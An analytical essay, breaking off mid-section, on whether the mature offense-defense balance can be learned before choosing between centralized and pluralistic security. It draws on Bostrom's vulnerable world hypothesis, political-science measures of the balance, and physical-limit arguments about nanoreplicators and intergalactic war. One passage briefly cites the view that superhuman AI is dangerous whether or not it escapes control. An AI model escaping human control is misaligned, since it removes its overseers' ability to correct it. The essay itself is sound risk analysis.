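# Can the long-run offense-defense balance be learned before choosing a security architecture?

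## The decision and the fact it depends on

The offense-defense balance compares how costly or difficult it is to attack successfully with how costly or difficult it is to prevent that attack, for stated actors, aims and conditions. It varies by attack channel, which is a physical or informational way of doing harm, such as a pathogen, a software exploit or a projectile. Encryption favors the defender because scrambling a message costs almost nothing, while reading it without the key can cost more than any attacker has. Intercontinental missiles favor the attacker because a country can spend hundreds of billions of dollars on interceptors, and its enemy can respond with faster missiles, more missiles, or a bomb in a shipping container docked near the capital. Both examples appear in *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post about who should control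 dangerous technology. One simple measure of the balance is the cost ratio, the attacker's cost divided by the defender's. If, hypothetically, stopping a $1 million missile takes $10 million of interceptors, the ratio is 0.1 and offense has the advantage. A ratio above 1 favors defense.

These examples concern existing technology. The balance is much harder to determine at technological maturity, which *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. This definition concerns what a civilization can do, whichever devices it has. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) points out that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, however long anyone explores. A mature civilization could therefore lack most conceivable weapons and still be near the limit of what weapons can achieve. Nobody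 knows whether the mature balance, meaning the offense-defense balance in that state, favors offense or defense.

The answer bears on the choice of a security architecture, the basic arrangement by which a civilization prevents catastrophic attacks. Under centralized security, one authority can monitor and stop dangerous activity everywhere. Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" illustrates the monitoring. Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers can send a drone or a police unit if something looks suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. Under pluralistic security, many independent powers protect themselves and check one another. The Cold War had a two-member version by the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had forces that could survive a first strike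 and hit back. Fire protection is a more ordinary example of decentralized defense, although public codes enforce part of it. Nielsen notes that as of 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire protection, including materials and detection, rather than trying to make matches safe.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Humanity has drawn white balls (beneficial inventions) and gray ones (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization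 has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, the first threshold is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

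1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that over 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, least of all where vital national security interests are involved.
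3. Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

His main example is a counterfactual history in which Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, also finds that a bomb needs only a metal object, two sheets of glass and a battery. Szilard could not keep the discovery secret, because he could not persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why. A ban on nuclear physics would lead every dismissed physicist to guess at the reason, and the ingredients would be too common to confiscate. Hundreds of cities would be at risk even if every bomber acted alone, because some of the millions of people able to build the device would want to use it, and threats of punishment would not stop those willing to die.

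Bostrom argues for strong policing and global governance by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping technological development altogether would require ending invention nearly everywhere, which he counts as an existential catastrophe itself, and slowing selected technologies would mostly delay the danger. Changing people's motives might also help little. He suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause mass destruction, might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be. If it is about equally likely to let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, then halving the number of willing attackers changes the outcome only in the few cases where the original number was barely enough to cause a catastrophe.

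The remaining option is to catch attackers before they act, but domestic police do not restrain the state that employs them. If a new technology let a country strike first and survive unharmed, governments would have reason to strike, and Bostrom thinks only effective global governance would reliably stop them. He adds that if even one state declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, someone there could release a pandemic that kills billions.

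He treats the hypothesis as open but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers the argument as one consideration in favor of stronger control and does not judge the overall case. The argument also applies only where protection is missing, because nobody needs to find every attacker in advance if people can easily survive an attack.

### Friendly worlds and degrees of vulnerability

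*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) proposes an opposing view, the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. Nielsen calls this a very rough converse of Bostrom's claim and deliberately avoids making it the strict negation. As worded, both hypotheses can be true, because a technology that reliably killed a fifth of humanity and never threatened the rest would meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation without ending civilization.

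Nielsen thinks people reach very different conclusions about how the world should be governed depending on which hypothesis they hold, often without having examined it. He assumed a friendly world for most of his life. It made sense, on that assumption, to pursue science aggressively and restrict only plainly harmful applications. For example, a government might ban leaded gasoline but not the basic research behind it. He now doubts that this principle can hold forever.

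By 2026 Nielsen had come to prefer asking how vulnerable the world is. He describes vulnerability as a spectrum along which the world moves as technology and institutions change. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous harm but posed no risk of human extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten human existence, but only by using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he writes, smaller actors can plausibly use bioengineering to cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost. This last claim is the most contestable because no small group has caused such destruction.

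Treating vulnerability as a matter of degree makes intermediate architectures easier to consider. Nielsen hopes for surveillance whose limits cryptography or physical design would enforce, so that nobody has to trust a governing authority, though he concedes that current understanding does not allow it. Bostrom has a similar idea in which several independent stakeholders must consent before a monitoring system operates. Neither proposal removes the choice, because someone still has to decide how much power to intervene should sit in one place. (Whether a single balance exists for the whole world is a separate dispute, which belongs to the wording of the question.)

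### Two ways to choose wrongly

If a civilization adopted pluralistic security in a world where offense dominates, many independent powers would hold weapons that none of them could stop. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that mutual deterrence breaks down as the number of actors grows. Suppose 1,000 actors each have an independent 0.1 percent chance per year of launching a catastrophic attack. The chance of at least one attack in the first year is about 63 percent. Lowering each actor's chance helps, but not for long if the number of actors keeps rising.

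The opposite mistake is to centralize security in a world where defense dominates. People who could have protected themselves have instead accepted an authority that can watch and stop anyone. Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could shield despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose itself on everyone. He also warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or interest group captured it, the incumbents might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way to govern. Nielsen summarizes the bargain as one in which the world survives and "you now live under Big Brother", but a defense-dominant world would have survived without it.

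The forum post's author is fairly relaxed about that outcome, because advanced AI might create such abundance that even a handful of rulers with a slight preference for other people's welfare could give everyone an excellent life while giving up very little. A commenter objects that people also have an urge to dominate others, and that this urge is often stronger. The commenter argues from history that the masses gained political weight when firearms let a peasant kill a knight. The commenter concludes that ordinary people need to keep some ability to threaten the powerful, and therefore welcomes cheap offensive weapons.

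The objection is a good reason to distrust plans that depend on generous rulers. But its conclusion holds only if weapons let small groups hurt the strongest powers but not destroy them. The commenter only asserts that this will stay true, and dismisses bioweapons as slow. Bostrom describes a case in which five semi-skilled people working for a year produce an agent that kills billions from a single release. If that is possible, spreading the capability protects nobody. So this political disagreement also depends partly on what weapons can do.

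Neither mistake corrects itself. A destroyed civilization cannot try again, and a mistaken choice of central authority is hard to detect. The public sees few attacks whether the authority is preventing them or they would have failed anyway, and the authority has a strong incentive to claim the credit.

### The mature balance and the transition

The balance at maturity may differ from the balance on the way there. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. In his nuclear example, the dangerous period begins when somebody discovers an easy way to make a nuclear bomb and ends when technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep explosions from doing unacceptable damage. If no such protection is possible and the technology is not lost, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

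The vulnerable world hypothesis is therefore different from the claim that the mature balance favors offense. The hypothesis could be true because of one terrible decade on the way to a mature world in which defenders hold every advantage. It also covers harms with no attacker, such as a much worse version of global warming driven by ordinary emissions. Someone convinced of the hypothesis would still not know the mature balance. The mature balance could also favor offense even if the hypothesis were false, since a civilization might pass safely through the transition only because nobody had yet found the worst weapons.

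In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) uses "recipe for ruin" for simple, inexpensive instructions that a small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Some recipes work only in certain surroundings. A pathogen, for example, may be deadly to one population and harmless to another that has immunity. Others depend on the order of invention. Nielsen's example is whether an effective missile shield arrives before or after several powers have deployed large missile forces. But there may also be "dominant" recipes that remain extremely hard to defend against whatever else a civilization has built. Nielsen considers one such recipe, an inexpensive way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, logically possible but implausible. He takes easily made self-replicating machines more seriously.

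The order of invention matters a lot during the transition. At maturity, both sides have had time to develop weapons and defenses, so the remaining question is largely whether dominant recipes exist. Bostrom similarly says that developing protective technologies first is not enough by itself if destruction still has the advantage at maturity.

Temporary central control, adopted for a dangerous transition, may be hard to relax once defenses catch up. Bostrom quotes a warning that a surveillance system, once established, would be hard to dismantle. Emergency powers that made sense for twenty years could then persist in a mature world that no longer needs them.

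### Choosing before the answer is known

Commitment is the point after which changing the architecture becomes very difficult or impossible. It may well come before maturity. Bostrom argues that a reliable worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build, while a newly discovered vulnerability might give only hours or days of warning, so the system would have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby. He calls the resulting danger "turnkey totalitarianism". A society can also commit without meaning to. Governments may add monitoring after each crisis until little goes unmonitored, or dangerous capabilities may spread so far that no authority could regain control of them.

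Building a weapon and using it would test whether the defenses hold, but no one would benefit from the result if they failed. The first nuclear test, in 1945, came close to being such an experiment. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller had worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the test confirmed them, but if they had been wrong, it would have ended life on Earth. Nine years after the test, physicists of comparable skill did make a serious error. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because a form of lithium that they had assumed would contribute nothing supplied much of the energy.

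A history without catastrophe also doesn't show that a world is safe. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains thinly coated in oxide. Fire would be essentially unknown there, and the inhabitants would have no reason to fear it until they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark. The sands could then burn across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, so the example illustrates how a vulnerable world could look safe but is not evidence of how common such worlds are.

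Postponing the choice in order to study the question for longer is also a choice, because conditions change during the study. The forum post makes this point about AI, arguing that training an advanced system gets cheaper as algorithms improve, so any later enforcement becomes more invasive and less effective the longer such systems spread. Nielsen (2025) likewise argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger is the power superhuman AI would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI escapes control. Defenses can spread too, but he has since observed that they often need coordination across a whole society, and institutions limit how fast that can happen.

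Cold War history gives some support to the worry about delay. Bostrom points out that all sides accepted that the nuclear threat was real, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Negotiation, objections and domestic opposition take time even when the stakes are clear.

The argument from spreading capabilities partly assumes that offense dominates. Early control looks urgent if it does, but if defenses turn out to be cheap, the spread does much less harm and an authority built in haste does more. Bostrom admits that even a standby system could make oppression more likely, although he thinks a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in panic. A weaker claim still holds without knowing the balance. As long as offense dominance has a substantial probability, each year of study carries a risk that central control will no longer be available if it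 turns out to have been needed.

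## Stating the question so that research can answer it

"Will offense or defense win at technological maturity?" is too vague to study, because the answer depends on who attacks, what they want and what protection is already in place. Political scientists have spent about fifty years trying to make the question precise for armies and states, and much of what they learned applies here too.

### The balance as a cost ratio

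Offense-defense theory holds that war is more likely when conquest is easy. Critics said that the theory had no agreed definition of the offense-defense balance and that nobody could measure it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed, and they argue that the critics exaggerate how hard it is to measure.

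*Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones 2001) describes their procedure. The analyst assumes that a defender has a certain level of forces, then estimates what a particular attacker would have to spend to mount a successful offensive. The estimate accounts for military technology, geography, nationalism and how far captured resources could help pay for the conquest. It leaves out the two states' overall power, and it also leaves out military skill by assuming that both sides choose the best forces and strategies open to them. The result holds for one pair of states and one campaign. Lynn-Jones calls the method complex but manageable, and notes that even a leading critic of the theory did something similar when he judged whether one army could break through another's lines.

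The assumption that both sides choose well fits the mature balance better than any historical war, since a civilization with nearly all feasible capabilities presumably knows good tactics too, though not everyone in it need have access to them. The territorial aim fits the mature balance badly, because someone who releases a pathogen isn't trying to hold land. The ratio still makes sense if the aim changes to killing people or destroying a society.

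Lynn-Jones describes a more literal way to measure the balance, a thought experiment set at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin. A defending commander gets a fixed sum to buy any existing conventional weapons at current prices. The two sides repeat the exercise, with more and more money for the attacking commander, until the attacker wins, say, 70 or 90 percent of the time. The attacker's final budget is the measure of the balance. Repeating this every year would show how technology was shifting the balance, much as a consumer price index tracks inflation using a somewhat arbitrary basket of goods.

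Nobody can run this exercise with weapons that don't exist yet, but it shows that a cost ratio is incomplete without a success rate. For illustration, an attacker who needs $2 million to win half the time may need $10 million to win nine times in ten, so the ratio between the same two sides depends on which success rate the analyst picks.

### Weapons, skill and aims

One old objection is that weapons have no fixed offensive or defensive character. The World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried to limit "offensive" weapons and failed. Lynn-Jones accepts that most weapons are hard to classify, though he considers military bridging equipment a fairly clear case because its main use is to get an attacking army across rivers in enemy territory. He answers that the theory doesn't need the classification. Cannons made castles easier to capture, even though both sides in a siege could fire them.

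Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) make a similar observation about AI in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*. Pattern-recognition software can detect an intrusion into a computer network or help design one that goes undetected, and the same system can favor offense in one field and defense in another. They conclude that whether the technology favors offense or defense depends on how people develop, deploy and control it.

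Whether nuclear weapons favor offense or defense depends on the attacker's aim. Long-range missiles favor an attacker who wants to destroy a city. Lynn-Jones reports that most proponents of offense-defense theory nonetheless think nuclear weapons gave defense a large advantage, because a state that conquers a nuclear-armed enemy is likely to be destroyed itself. That claim is about conquest, so it is compatible with the first. For a civilization worried about catastrophic attacks, the relevant aim is destruction, and the threat of retaliation deters only attackers who want to survive and can be identified.

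A more serious objection is that technology matters less than what people do with it. Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, argues that strategic and tactical choices are the key determinants of the balance, and claims that his theory outperforms the orthodox technology-based one. In Lynn-Jones's summary, attackers on a modern battlefield succeed when they concentrate their forces at one point, stay dispersed and hidden, suppress the defenders' fire and move quickly through any gap. Their chances are better if the defenders deployed too shallowly or kept no mobile reserve. *Military Power* (2005), a review of Biddle's later book, describes a weaker claim, that how forces are used matters about as much as their size and technology.

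If Biddle is right, physics alone can't determine the mature balance. His evidence comes from modern land battles, however, and Lynn-Jones doubts that it applies to guerrilla wars or to periods before the late nineteenth century. He also points out that analysts may be unable to measure an army's skill until it has fought, which is too late for someone who needs the answer beforehand. How much skill matters probably varies by attack channel. A contagious pathogen spreads without the attacker's direction once released, but detecting it, making a vaccine and persuading people to get vaccinated all require competent organizations. An estimate should therefore consider the defenses that a society would actually build and maintain, which may be much worse than the best that are physically possible.

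One response is to include everything that affects conquest in the balance. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera does this, counting military doctrine, geography, political order, alliances and collective security along with technology. Richard Betts called the result a "gross megavariable". Lynn-Jones notes that combining so many factors relies on the author's estimates and can hide large errors. For example, Van Evera rated beliefs about the balance before World War II as close to reality because opposite mistakes by different countries canceled out.

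Van Evera's definition also can't be used to choose between security architectures, because it counts a collective security system as part of the balance, and such a system is itself part of a security architecture. It is better to hold the available technology fixed and estimate how well each architecture would cope with it.

Lynn-Jones advises scholars to stop looking for *the* offense-defense balance and to pick whichever measure suits what they want to explain. He thinks a single worldwide value, set by technology, may have strong effects only when it is extreme. Such an extreme is a real possibility at maturity. A dominant recipe of the kind Nielsen describes, cheap and always hard to defend against, would favor the attacker in every conflict where someone was willing to use it.

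### Two directions and several rivals

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay from the blog The Course Correct, argues that the idea of a single balance misleads people who want to make the world safer by speeding up defensive technology. In its example, an invented country called Countryland wants half the mountainous territory of another, Nationplace. Countryland must spend three times as much to attack as Nationplace must spend to defend, a ratio of 3:1 in favor of defense. If Countryland wanted all the territory, Nationplace's small population might be spread too thin, and the ratio could fall to 1:1.

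Nationplace could also be the attacker. Countryland is exposed, and Nationplace has built its forces for attack, so each dollar that Nationplace spends on offense obliges Countryland to spend six on defense. The ratio in this direction is 1:6. Multiplying the two gives the compound balance, a measure that the essay takes from Glaser and Kaufmann:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

A value below 1 means that both countries get more from attack than from defense. A dollar Countryland spends on attack offsets about 33 cents of Nationplace's defense, while a dollar it spends on defense offsets about 17 cents of Nationplace's attack. For Nationplace, the figures are $6 and $3. Offense is therefore twice as effective as defense for each country, even though Countryland is at a disadvantage in both attack and defense. The Course Correct concludes that Countryland may feel pressure to strike first.

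The compound balance compares what a dollar buys in attack and in defense, but ignores total costs. A country that can defend itself completely for a small sum has little reason to attack, even if a dollar buys much less defense than attack. The balance also ignores what each country wants, and the essay acknowledges that who attacks first depends on strategy and context.

The essay then adds a third country, Stateground, which is Countryland's other neighbor and has secretly stockpiled contagious biological weapons. Stateground has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. Countryland now builds walls and fortifications along its borders. These raise the ratio for Nationplace's attack from 1:6 to 1:1 and the compound balance between Countryland and Nationplace from 1:2 to 3:1, but they also reduce the danger of disease spreading back to Stateground. Suppose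 the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground is now 1:50. The geometric mean of the two compound balances is √(3 × 0.02), or roughly 1:4, which favors offense. The Course Correct offers this average only as one possibility and leaves open how balances should be combined.

The mechanism is plausible, but the arithmetic omits the balance with Stateground before the walls went up. Without that number, one can't show that the walls made the whole system worse, because the average fell only if the earlier balance was better than about 1:8. Averaging is also a poor rule for catastrophes. If the ratio with Nationplace were 100:1 in favor of defense, the average would be above 1, but Stateground could still kill everyone in Countryland. Countryland needs to know the chance that at least one attacker succeeds.

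### When the attacker is one person

Much of this theory assumes two states that could each attack the other. The Course Correct treats lone-wolf bioterrorism as an exception because the defender is known in advance. Corsi and colleagues go further and drop the pair of adversaries, treating society as the party that an AI system harms or protects.

With one direction fixed, the compound balance no longer applies. A city can't make itself safer by threatening to release a pathogen at an unknown person, and that person isn't building weapons out of fear of the city. The nearest thing to a preemptive strike is an arrest, which requires finding the attacker first. That leaves a second ratio to estimate, the cost of hiding preparations relative to the cost of detecting them. Centralized security depends heavily on this ratio, because even an authority with unlimited power to intervene won't know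 where to go if someone can assemble a weapon at home from common materials without leaving any trace.

Two of the essay's lessons carry over. The ratio depends on what the attacker is trying to do, and a defense in one place can move the danger somewhere else. Someone who can't get past a country's defenses against pathogens may attack its software or its power grid instead, so anyone estimating the ratio has to assume that attackers will choose the channel where they are most likely to succeed. Protection against individuals can also change what states do. If a country had filters and vaccines that protected its own population from nearly any pathogen, it could release one abroad with less fear of infecting itself, just as Stateground could once the walls were up.

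The ratio of attack cost to defense cost is a poor guide here, because a defense can cost far more than an attack and still be worth buying. Suppose a lone attacker can threaten the world for $100,000 and reliable protection costs $10 billion, a ratio of 0.00001. The protection costs $1.25 for each of eight billion people, and if it works against every such attacker, the world should buy it. The ratio becomes decisive only when each additional attacker forces the defender to spend more. This is roughly how missiles work, since each one launched needs its own interceptor, while a vaccine given once protects against any number of people releasing the same virus.

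### The share of attempts that defense must stop

The choice of architecture depends on how often attacks would succeed, which depends on how many are attempted and what share of them defense stops. An attempt begins when someone starts preparing an attack, and defense stops it if anything prevents the catastrophe, whether an arrest, a faulty weapon or a vaccine. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 actors are capable of a catastrophic attack, and each has a probability of 0.0001 of attempting one in any given year. Together they would make an average of 0.1 attempts a year, or about 10 in a century.

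If defense stops a share *s* of attempts, the expected number of successes in a century is 10(1 − *s*). When attempts are independent, the chance that none succeeds is *e* raised to the power −10(1 − *s*). For that chance to be 90 percent, 10(1 − *s*) has to equal 0.105, so defense must stop about 99 percent of attempts. With a million actors there would be 10,000 attempts in a century, and defense would have to stop about 99.999 percent of them.

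| Capable actors | Expected attempts in a century | Share to stop for a 90% chance of no success | Share to stop for a 99% chance of no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | none | about 90% |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 99% | about 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 99.999% | about 99.9999% |

If only ten actors had the capability, the century would probably pass without anyone trying to use it, and pluralistic security could meet the looser standard without any defense. Limiting who has a capability can therefore substitute for stopping its use.

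These shares are far from the success rates in the Fort Irwin exercise. A defense might stop 90 percent of attacks cheaply, and so have an excellent cost ratio, but be unable to stop more at any price. In the 1,000-actor example it would let through an average of one attack per century, which means a 63 percent chance of at least one in that time. The useful question is what it would cost to hold attackers to a success rate of 1 percent, or of 0.001 percent.

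Stopping a very high share of attacks need not be prohibitively expensive. Suppose each layer of defense stops 90 percent of the attacks that get past the others. Two layers stop 99 percent and five stop 99.999 percent, so three more layers offset a thousandfold increase in capable actors. This holds only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons, because extra layers add nothing against someone who knows a trick that defeats them all.

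Shared weaknesses also make the average share of attacks stopped ambiguous. A defense that independently lets each attack through with a probability of 1 percent stops 99 percent of attacks on average, and so does one that has a 1 percent chance of being useless against every attack and otherwise works perfectly. Over ten expected attacks, the first has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once, while the second has about a 1 percent chance. An estimate should therefore include whether failures would occur separately or together.

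The calculation also treats the number of attempts as fixed, but some attackers will give up if they expect to fail, and others will try harder after watching earlier attempts fail. States may also respond abruptly to a change in the balance. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) builds a series of models, from a single confrontation with fixed arms to a repeated contest in which states choose their arms and war is a series of operations. Moving from an extreme defensive advantage to an extreme offensive one switches the game out of a peaceful equilibrium, in which no state gains by changing its behavior on its own. Near such a switch, a small decline in defense could produce many more attempts.

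### A question that can be answered

A usable version of the question has to specify seven things.

1. **Actors.** How many individuals, groups and states could mount an attack, and how likely is each to try in a given year? For attacks that rely on AI, Corsi and colleagues identify several influences on the number, including who can access a system, how its developer releases it and how easily others can modify it.
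2. **Aims.** Killing 15 percent of humanity, which meets Bostrom's threshold for devastation, is a different task from conquering a country or killing everyone.
3. **Attack channels.** The list should cover every known way of achieving the aim and leave some allowance for unknown ones.
4. **Deployed defenses.** These are the protections that people would really have under each architecture, run by institutions of ordinary competence.
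5. **Time span.** Over an unlimited period, any constant rate of successful attack ends in catastrophe. Extending the 1,000-actor example from one century to ten raises the required share from about 99 to 99.9 percent.
6. **Tolerated loss.** Somebody has to say what chance of catastrophe is acceptable over that span. This is a value judgment that research can inform but can't make.
7. **Threshold.** At what level of risk would the preferred architecture change?

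The threshold depends on how bad the alternative would be. Suppose that centralized security would leave a 2 percent chance of a catastrophic attack in a century and add a 20 percent chance of lasting tyranny, and that someone considers tyranny half as bad as catastrophe. Together, these risks are as bad as a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. That person should prefer pluralistic security if its risk of catastrophe is below 12 percent, assuming that it carries no comparable risk of tyranny. To stay below that limit with 1,000 actors, as before, independent powers would have to stop about 98.7 percent of attempts. Someone who considered tyranny only a tenth as bad as catastrophe would accept a risk of just 4 percent, which would require stopping about 99.6 percent of attempts.

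Researchers only need to know whether the share that defense would stop is above or below the threshold. If the best estimate were 80 percent, or 99.99 percent, both of these people could choose despite a fairly large error. If it were 99 percent, they would disagree, and even a small error could change either person's choice.

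## Reasoning from physical limits

Someone who only needs to know whether the long-run offense-defense balance is above or below a threshold may not have to build or test any weapons. Physical laws limit how much energy an attack can deliver, how fast it can arrive and how well it can hide, and they limit defenders too. If a defense that people could clearly build would stop even the worst attack that physics allows, the details of the weapon don't matter.

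### Ceilings and floors

An analyst using this method lists the attack channels, works out what physics permits the attacker and the defender to do in each, and compares the two. The comparison usually covers energy, speed, ease of detection and cost.

A law of nature puts an upper bound on what any technology can do, as the speed of light limits how fast a missile can travel. A worked-out design gives a lower bound, because a mature civilization can do at least that well. To show that defense wins, we need an upper bound on attack and a lower bound on defense, and to show that offense wins, we need the reverse. Comparing the best known missile with the best known interceptor can't show which wins, because both are only lower bounds and a mature civilization might improve on either.

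The engineer K. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on molecular manufacturing, uses the term exploratory engineering for the study of systems that known physics allows but nobody can yet build. An exploratory engineer picks designs that are easy to analyze and leaves wide margins for error, so the real technology should perform better than the study estimates. The study therefore gives a lower estimate of what is possible, but doesn't predict what people will build or when. In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that a liquid-fueled rocket could leave the Earth, more than fifty years before one put a satellite into orbit.

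A bound also has to apply to the right quantity. An online analysis, *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), examines whether a civilization could use the black hole at the center of its galaxy as a weapon against another galaxy. The Milky Way's black hole could hold about 2 × 10^54 joules of extractable energy if it spins as fast as possible, more than the Sun would emit in 10^20 years. But a jet of particles that spreads by one degree would be about 44,000 light-years wide when it reached the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. If it were as powerful as the jet observed in the galaxy M87, it would deliver about a twenty-millionth of the energy that the Earth gets from sunlight. The limit on available energy is almost irrelevant here because the attacker can't deliver enough of it to the target.

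### Machines that eat the biosphere

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, is an early application of the method to self-replicating machines, one candidate for a dominant recipe. Freitas considered microscopic robots that consume living things and turn them into more robots. He didn't need a blueprint because any such robot must use energy to take living matter apart and rebuild it, and that energy ends up as heat.

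Freitas assumed that converting biomass would take about 100 megajoules per kilogram. Eating the whole biosphere would then release a fixed amount of heat, and the robots' speed would determine how much the Earth warmed. Robots slow enough to add only about 4°C would need some 20 months to finish. Faster robots would release heat more quickly and be easier to detect. He concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough for defenders to respond. He recommended continuous infrared satellite surveillance of the Earth's surface, research on countermeasures, and a moratorium on experiments with artificial life in nonbiological hardware.

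This is a lot to learn about machines that nobody has designed. Still, the 100 megajoules is an assumption based on foreseeable designs, and more efficient robots would give off less heat. Global temperature would also give a late warning, because a population that doubles at a steady rate consumes about half of its total food in the last doubling, and thirty doublings before the end it is about a billionth of its final size. For an earlier warning, satellites would have to find small hot patches, and somebody would then need a countermeasure that worked. The heat calculation gives more support for detecting the patches than for having a working countermeasure.

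### War between galaxies

The most ambitious recent example is *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Wiblin presented its argument in a 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. In the scenario, two civilizations occupy neighboring galaxies, and each harnesses the energy of every star in its own galaxy. Neither has anything useful left to invent, and nothing travels faster than light. These conditions are close to the definition of technological maturity, so the result seems directly relevant to the mature balance.

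Wiblin considers three weapons, starting with lasers. A synchronized shot powered by huge numbers of stars might deliver 10^35 watts, the output of about 260 million Suns, to a planet-sized target in the other galaxy. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10^32 joules, which Wiblin says the laser would deliver in a few microseconds, although his figures imply about a millisecond. The victims would get no warning, because the first light to reach them would be the beam.

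An attacker in Andromeda would struggle to aim, because it sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago and its beam needs another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit after that long, but habitats with engines don't. Ignoring gravity, a habitat that changed its speed by one meter per second would end up about a thousand times the Earth–Sun distance from its predicted position after those 5 million years. Widening the beam to cover that much space makes it too weak to do serious damage.

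The second weapon is a projectile moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Each kilogram carries the energy of 28 megatons of TNT at 0.9 of light speed and 131 megatons at 0.99, according to calculations in *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*, so the projectile needs no explosive. It can carry sensors and thrusters, which let it pick a target when it arrives and steer toward it. But it travels more slowly than light, which gives the defender time to respond. The defender can also deflect the projectile instead of destroying it, because space is so empty that a projectile pushed far enough off course will probably hit nothing.

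An invasion fleet has to slow down at its destination. A rocket brakes by firing its exhaust toward the defenders, who Wiblin says would see it coming for thousands of years. Braking also takes a lot of fuel. If, for example, a ship burns nine tons of fuel to stop one ton of cargo, something has to accelerate all ten tons at the start. If the ship does this itself with the same kind of engine, it must leave home weighing a hundred tons. The surviving invaders then face an entrenched enemy with all its industry nearby, while their own supply lines stretch across millions of light-years.

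A prepared defender would therefore move its population from planets into billions of habitats on randomly shifting orbits, fueled by hydrogen taken from stars. It would keep sensors far outside the galaxy and spread dust along likely approaches to damage projectiles and make them visible. It would also hide enough weapons to retaliate after a first strike. Wiblin concludes that an attacker would almost certainly use more resources in such a war than it could gain.

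### How much warning a defender gets

The defense against projectiles depends on seeing them early. Light from an object at distance *d* arrives after *d*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light, and an object moving at speed *v* arrives after *d*/*v*. The warning time is the difference:

warning = *d*/*v* − *d*/*c*

Suppose a defender first sees a projectile one light-hour away, farther than Jupiter is from the Sun. The light takes 3,600 seconds to arrive. At 0.9 of light speed the projectile takes 4,000 seconds, so the defender has 400 seconds of warning. At 0.99 of light speed the warning falls to about 36 seconds.

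| Distance at first sighting | Warning at 0.5 of light speed | Warning at 0.9 | Warning at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One light-hour | 1 hour | 400 seconds | about 36 seconds |
| One light-year | 1 year | about 41 days | about 3.7 days |
| 2.5 million light-years | 2.5 million years | about 278,000 years | about 25,000 years |

Higher projectile speeds favor the attacker. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 of light speed takes less than five times as much energy per kilogram and cuts the warning time by a factor of 11. The defender can compensate by detecting projectiles farther out. A distant outpost may spot a cold, dark object that telescopes at home would miss, but its alarm can't travel faster than light. The long warning times in the bottom row require someone to detect the launch itself from another galaxy.

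### Objections to the intergalactic argument

An anonymous online critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raises nine objections to Millidge's essay but says the essay's conclusion is probably right. Some of the objections are good, but others contain errors.

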